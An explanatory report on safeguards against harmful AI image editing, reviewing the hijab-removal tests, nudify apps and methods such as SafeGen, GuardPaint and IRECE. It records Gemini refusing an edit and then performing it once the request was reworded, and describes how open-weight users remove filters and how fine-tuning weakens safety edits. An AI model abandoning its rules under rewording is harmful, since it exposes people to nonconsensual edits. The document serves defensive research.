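The Guardian reporter Johana Bhuiyan published a small test of such rules on 1 October 2026. SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026) reports that Bhuiyan gave four AI assistants a picture of a woman in a hijab and asked them to remove the hijab. The woman was AI-generated, so the edit harmed no real person.

ChatGPT and Grok removed the hijab. Gemini at first replied that it could not remove clothing or head coverings without the person's consent, but it removed the hijab after Bhuiyan reworded the request. Claude, which doesn't edit images, replied that it would not make this edit even if it could. ChatGPT also removed a Sikh man's turban and a nun's habit.

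Bhuiyan then asked ChatGPT and Grok to remove a woman's dress, and both declined. ChatGPT said that a hijab covers only the head, whereas removing the dress would expose the woman's body. Grok offered milder edits instead, some of which would still have left her partly undressed. *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (Tech Times UK, 2026) calls the safeguards inconsistent, but ChatGPT's explanation is consistent enough in treating exposed skin as the harm.

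Both requests combined a picture with a typed instruction, and the refusals over the dress show that the two products could apply a rule to that kind of input. The rule didn't cover hijabs, which is a different problem from a learned rule failing to carry over to pictures. It would be strange for either product to refuse a text-only version of the request, since a picture of a woman with uncovered hair is an ordinary portrait. The edit is harmful because this particular woman covers her hair, which a filter that checks only the finished picture cannot detect.

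Al-Khatahtbeh alleges that removing her hijab "specifically targeted her religious presentation and identity". A rule that only prevents skin from being exposed would not address that part of her complaint, even if it worked perfectly.

Gemini failed in a different way, stating a suitable rule and then breaking it when the request was reworded. The picture stayed the same, so the weakness was in how Gemini handled the text. But the test involved only a few requests, and assistants can answer the same request differently each time. Grok's refusal over the dress suggests tighter rules than in January, but it is weak evidence on its own.

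### Failed transfer, missing rule or safeguard never applied

Harmful edits can get through for at least three reasons. In failed transfer, the product blocks a request made in words but allows it when the user supplies a picture. With a missing rule, the product isn't supposed to block the request in either form. In the third case, a suitable safeguard exists, but nobody has applied it to that product or route.

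Nudify apps use AI to undress people in photographs. Apple and Google prohibit them, but Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026) reports that test accounts for a 13-year-old boy had access to 135 of them through the companies' app stores. People had downloaded the apps 5.5 billion times, though that total includes people who used them for other purposes. Some apps kept working on the test phones after the stores had removed them. Better safety training at OpenAI or Google would not stop an app that runs on another developer's model.

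Public cases in which safety training on text prompts failed to carry over to images are harder to find. *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (Mwende, 2025) describes one possible example, relaying a Wired report that people had used Gemini and ChatGPT to make revealing images from photographs of clothed women. The controlled experiments are still much better evidence of this failure, because they compare the same model's response to words and to pictures.

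| Case | Best fit | Evidence that would change this |
|---|---|---|
| Grok edits showing adults in revealing clothing, before 14 January | Missing rule | Grok refused similar requests made without a photograph |
| Grok images of minors and explicit images of real people | Unclear | Logs of ordinary requests, with and without photographs |
| Grok's standalone app and website after 14 January, as Virginia alleges | Safeguard never applied | The same block was active there and users got around it |
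| ChatGPT and Grok removing a hijab | Missing rule | A company policy that already prohibited the edit |
| Gemini removing a hijab after refusing | None of the three: the rule failed when the wording changed | Repeated tests in which the original wording also worked |
| Nudify apps in the app stores | Safeguard never applied | The apps used models with active safeguards that failed only on photographs |

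## Choosing safeguards for picture inputs

If a product has no rule against an edit, its developer has to write one. If a rule exists but works only for text, the developer needs a safeguard that also works on pictures. The developer can train this safeguard into the model, build it into the generation process, or add it to the software around the model.

### Training on pictures

The obvious remedy is to include pictures in the safety training. SafeGen, one of the methods in Han and Li's comparison, uses only pictures for this training. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) argue in *SafeGen* that there are too many phrases with a sexual meaning to list, so they tried to stop the model from drawing nudity whatever the prompt.

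They changed only the self-attention layers, where parts of the picture draw on each other without the prompt. The training data consisted of 100 sets of three pictures: a nude picture, the same picture with a thick mosaic over the explicit areas, and an everyday photograph. The program added noise to the pictures and trained the model with a blank prompt on two losses, shown here in simplified form:

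mosaic loss = ‖ε̂(nₜ, t, ∅) − (ε + n − m)‖²

preservation loss = ‖ε̂(bₜ, t, ∅) − ε‖²

Here n, m and b are the latents of the nude, mosaic and everyday pictures, and nₜ and bₜ are noised versions of n and b. The mosaic loss teaches the model to treat the difference between the nude picture and its mosaic as noise, so that denoising leaves the mosaic. The preservation loss is the ordinary diffusion training loss, with nine times the weight of the mosaic loss.

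Li and colleagues report that SafeGen removed 99.4 percent of sexual content in tests with text prompts. It did much worse in Han and Li's test on 4,703 risky prompts. Not counting feet, bellies and armpits, a detector found 232 exposed body parts in SafeGen's images, compared with 435 in the original model's.

SafeGen's low scores in the image-to-image test described earlier (18.8 percent with nude starting pictures and 59.2 percent with the clothed one) are surprising for a method that trained on noised nude pictures. One possible reason is that SafeGen trained with a blank prompt, whereas Han and Li's prompt named nudity. At the usual guidance setting, the program multiplies the estimate with the prompt by 7.5 and subtracts 6.5 times the estimate without it. Suppose SafeGen's training moves the blank-prompt estimate towards the mosaic by an amount s, but moves the estimate with the prompt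 by only a fraction k of that. The guided estimate then moves by:

7.5 · k · s − 6.5 · s

The result moves towards the mosaic by s if k is 1, but away from it by 0.5s if k is 0.8. The training helps only if k is above about 0.87.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the same formula applies when the model works from text alone, and SafeGen blocked most hostile prompts in that case. At strength 0.5 the model also skips the first half of the steps, so it has fewer steps in which to cover anything up. With the clothed picture, the latent contains nothing to cover until the model has begun to remove the person's clothes in response to the prompt.

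VisualErase, described earlier, also trains on pictures but computes its loss both with a blank prompt and with the picture's own text. Its developers could rarely recover nudity from the finished model. A developer protecting a photo editor could also add neutral instructions such as "make it brighter" to the training, since users of an editor type instructions like these.

Safety training adds little or no computation to generating each picture, and the training itself can take little compute. Collecting unsafe pictures with suitable safe versions is harder. For child sexual abuse material it is impossible, because developers cannot lawfully hold the examples.

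### Teaching an editor to return safe pictures

Inpainting models and instruction-following editors are already trained on pictures, so safety examples can take the same form as their ordinary training data. Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues (2026) did this in *GuardPaint* for an inpainting version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They paired unsafe prompts with unsafe pictures, masked the offending region in each picture, and trained the model to fill it safely.

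They then trained it further by comparing it with a frozen copy of itself:

g = (frozen copy's error in the masked region) − (trained model's error there)

A positive g means the trained model reconstructs the hidden region better than the copy. The loss rewards this when the original picture was safe and penalises it when the picture was unsafe. Examples of nudity count five times as much as safe ones, and examples of violence twelve times.

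This training closely matches what happens when a user masks part of a photograph and asks for something forbidden. But Dhoot and colleagues built the model to repair pictures while a text-to-image generator is making them. They tested it with hostile prompts and masks drawn by another program, so it is unclear how well the model would handle users' own photographs and masks.

Black Forest Labs put its released image editor, FLUX.1 Kontext, through several rounds of fine-tuning to stop users from creating child sexual abuse material and nonconsensual intimate images, either from a prompt or by transforming an uploaded picture, according to the model card in NVIDIA's *black forest labs flux 1 kontext dev*. Outside testers helped evaluate 21 checkpoints of the open and commercial versions. The company also worked with the Internet Watch Foundation, a nonprofit that combats online abuse, to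 remove known abuse material from its post-training data, according to NVIDIA's *flux 1 kontext dev*.

This fine-tuning has a narrow target. In the test described earlier, FLUX.1 Kontext still returned nudity for most of the sexual pictures testers uploaded. Those pictures came from an image generator and showed no real victims, so the result may not be a failure by the company's standards. A buyer who wants to block all nudity would need another safeguard.

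### Replacing part of the picture during generation

Developers can also intervene while the picture is forming. Weng and colleagues propose a method called IRECE for models from which a concept has already been erased. It works as follows:

1. The model denoises the latent as usual until timestep 781 of 1,000, which is the eleventh of 50 steps.
2. The program gives a denoiser the name of the erased concept, such as "dog", and reads from each cross-attention layer how strongly every location matches that name.
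3. It enlarges these attention maps to a common size and adds them up.
4. It marks every location with a score of at least 0.4.
5. It replaces the marked part of the latent with fresh random noise and leaves the rest alone.
6. The model continues denoising with the user's own prompt.

With M for the mask (1 in the marked area and 0 elsewhere) and ξ for the fresh noise, the replacement is:

zₜ ← (1 − M) · zₜ + M · ξ

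At timestep 781, an ordinary noised latent weights noise at about 0.98 and the picture at 0.21, so pure noise is fairly similar to it. The model then has 40 steps to fill the gap from its surroundings, much as in inpainting.

Weng and colleagues tested IRECE with an empty prompt, starting from latents that each erased model produced by inverting the pictures itself. The share of outputs showing the erased object fell from 92.9 to 35.1 percent for ESD, from 94.9 to 54.4 percent for UCE and from 94.4 to 42.2 percent for Receler. Airplanes, birds, deer, ships and trucks tended to disappear, and cars, cats, dogs, frogs and horses to turn into something else.

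These are large improvements, but even the best result leaves the object in more than a third of the outputs. UCE's weaker result may be related to the attention maps. According to the paper's main text, these come from the original model, but the detailed algorithm takes them from the erased model in this setting. UCE changes how the model responds to the concept's name, so a UCE model might mark the wrong area when it is used to locate a dog.

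The service also has to tell IRECE which concept to look for, so the method suits a short list of objects better than a broad rule against harmful pictures. It can't enforce a rule that depends on whether the person in a photograph consented. A guided run of 50 steps calls the denoiser about 100 times, so one extra call per concept would add roughly 1 percent to the computation, and searching for 100 concepts one at a time would about double it. If the maps come from the original model, the service must also keep that model in memory.

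IRECE's published settings don't carry over directly to image-to-image generation. At strength 0.5, the model starts near timestep 500, so it skips the point where IRECE intervenes. A developer could intervene later, but the latent then contains less noise and the model has fewer steps left to redraw the gap. Testing IRECE on pictures without the concept would also be worthwhile, since a misplaced mask would damage a harmless edit.

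GuardPaint checks for kinds of harm, namely nudity and violence, instead of a named concept. A classifier examines the unfinished picture, usually after 70 to 80 percent of the steps, when the content has become visible. If it flags a region, the inpainting model described above generates five repairs. The program accepts the best one only if the classifier rates it safer than the original and good enough in quality and prompt match.

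At each check, GuardPaint runs its classifier once on a harmless picture. If the picture has one flagged region, it runs the classifier six times and inpainting five times, and must also put the repair back into the latent. The classifier detected 78 percent of the nude pictures in its test set, so GuardPaint would probably leave a fair number unrepaired.

### Checks on uploads and outputs

An upload check misses ordinary photographs that users want to turn into sexual ones, so a service also needs an output check. Both checks add running costs and produce false alarms.

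In *SafeVision*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained a guardrail that takes a written policy as input along with the picture, so an operator can add a new category without retraining it. Its accuracy was 92.0 percent on a large set of web images and 91.3 percent on a more varied set of 2,863 pictures. It takes about 300 milliseconds per picture, and is more accurate than GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and more than 16 times as fast.

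A check that is 92 percent accurate can still raise many false alarms. Suppose a service receives a million uploads, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its check is right 92 percent of the time on both harmful and harmless pictures. The check would stop 920 harmful pictures and wrongly flag 79,920 harmless ones. A buyer should therefore ask for the false-alarm rate on ordinary photographs.

Guardrails can also do well on one test and badly on another. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* introduces SafeGuard-VL, a guardrail built on the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL, and tests it on UnsafeBench, which supplied the pictures for EditSafetyBench. SafeGuard-VL had an F1 score of 72.2, compared with 41.7 for Qwen2.5-VL. F1 combines the share of unsafe pictures that a guardrail finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. SafeGuard-VL scored 89.0 on sexual pictures but only 50.6 on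 hateful ones, a pattern similar to that of the commercial editors.

The improvement almost disappeared when the rules changed. The researchers labelled the same pictures under five policies, from one that allowed everything to one that prohibited kissing. A version of SafeGuard-VL averaged 49.4, and the untrained base model averaged 48.7. The gap was also small on the two policies closest to mainstream standards, where SafeGuard-VL scored 35.9 and 72.6 and the base model scored 37.4 and 70.9. Another guardrail, QwenGuard-7B, scored 84.6 on its own developers' benchmark but 32.8 across the five policies.

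Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, also found that existing guardrails perform poorly when the policy changes. They tested guardrails on 265 pictures, each with about seven or eight policy prompts. Their own guardrail did better, and it needed training on matched pairs of cases, one that should pass and one that should be blocked. A company that wrote a new rule about removing religious clothing could not assume that its guardrail would apply the rule correctly. It would have to test the guardrail on pairs of similar requests, one that the rule allows and one that it forbids.

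Some systems repair an unsafe output instead of blocking it. In *SafeEditor*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model that examines a generated picture, explains what is wrong and edits it. They let it run for up to three rounds when comparing it with output filters. In a test with many harmless prompts that sound harmful, two filters wrongly rejected 10.5 and 31.4 percent of the safe pictures, while SafeEditor rejected 0.13 percent.

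This comparison makes SafeEditor look better than it should, because it counts a mistake only if the picture is still unacceptable after all the edits. It doesn't count cases where SafeEditor needlessly changes a harmless picture and then accepts it. Someone editing a family photograph would mind such a change more than someone who had typed a prompt, but Zhang and colleagues tested only pictures generated from text.

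Das and colleagues tried to keep such changes small with AntiMirror, which alters only the facial features that make a celebrity recognisable. They say it is unclear how to find equally specific features for other kinds of unacceptable content.

### Judging the picture and the instruction together

SafeVision and SafeGuard-VL check a picture against a policy, but they don't check what the user wants to do with it. If used to screen uploads, they would miss edits like those on Grok, which started from harmless photographs. A joint guardrail checks the photograph and the instruction together.

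A safeguard should normally allow edits that reduce harm, such as blurring a victim's face or covering a wound, unless the picture is child sexual abuse material. The user already has the original, so refusing the edit doesn't remove that picture from circulation and may lead the user to share it uncensored. Yang and colleagues say a safety-aware system should ideally allow these edits even on unsafe pictures, but Gemini and GPT blocked about a fifth of them.

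A combined risk score for the picture and the instruction does not solve this. When Yang and colleagues scored unsafe pictures with OpenAI's moderation tool, the average was 0.195 with a neutral instruction and slightly higher, 0.219, with a request to hide or soften the harmful content, perhaps because such requests mention the harm. With averages in that order, no cut-off could block most requests to sharpen a violent picture and allow most requests to blur it.

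The guardrail would do better to check whether the edit makes the picture more harmful than the upload. The service should allow blurring, which makes the picture less harmful, and refuse to undress someone, which makes it more harmful. Brightening a violent photograph changes little, so whether to allow it depends on the service's policy. An output check could then compare the result with the upload, since the editor might fail to blur the right area, or a user might describe a harmful edit as a protective one.

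There is little evidence on how well joint guardrails work for editing. Yang and colleagues left them out of their benchmark because existing guardrails don't focus on editing. OpenAI lists a joint guardrail for its newer editor but doesn't report its effect separately. A joint guardrail would also need to run on every request, and a model that can judge an edit in context is likely to cost more to run than a simple nudity classifier.

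### Hosted services and downloadable weights

A hosted service can combine all these safeguards, and its users can't remove them. The provider can update a filter as soon as it finds a gap. It can also refuse a whole type of edit, as X did when it blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

If a company publishes a model's weights, other people decide which safeguards to keep. Li and colleagues note that users of open-source models can easily remove outside filters from the code. Users can also leave out IRECE and GuardPaint, because both run alongside the model. The hosted version of Qwen's editor blocked some requests, while the open model blocked none.

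Withholding image-editing features would not help much, because people who download an ordinary text-to-image model can add image-to-image generation and inpainting without further training.

Safety built into a model's weights is harder to remove, but later fine-tuning can weaken it. *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025) reports that a safety edit to a FLUX model reduced the number of unsafe images from 11 to 3, and that fine-tuning then raised it to 7. With so few images, the rise could be chance, but results on Stable Diffusion 1.4 were similar. People often fine-tune downloaded models to add a style or a subject, so they might weaken the safety training by accident.

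A company that publishes a model's weights cannot stop people from running it without external safety checks, so it should focus on safety training with picture inputs and test the model with all of those checks switched off.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

The table shows where published tests at least partly support a safeguard. "Indirect" means researchers tested an upload check on pictures but not as part of an image editor. The table omits output checks because they examine the finished picture and apply to every row.

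| Picture input | Training | During generation | Upload check | Joint check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting picture for image-to-image | ForceForget: nudity, at one strength and with one prompt | None | Indirect | None |
| Masked photograph | STEREO and gradient ascent: harmless objects, with damage to other images | None | Indirect | None |
| Reference image through an adapter | ESD-u: partial, for sexual content | None | Indirect | None |
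| Learned embedding | STEREO and VisualErase: one artist's style. Receler: partial, for objects | None | Indirect, if the service fits the embedding | None |
| Inverted latent | VisualErase: nudity and one artist's style | IRECE: partial, for everyday objects | Indirect | None |
| Sketch, pose or edge map | None | None | None | None |
| Photograph in an instruction-following editor | Black Forest Labs: abusive sexual images, with text and picture results combined | UVR: partial, for nudity | Hosted Qwen: mainly sexual pictures, possibly through an output check | None |
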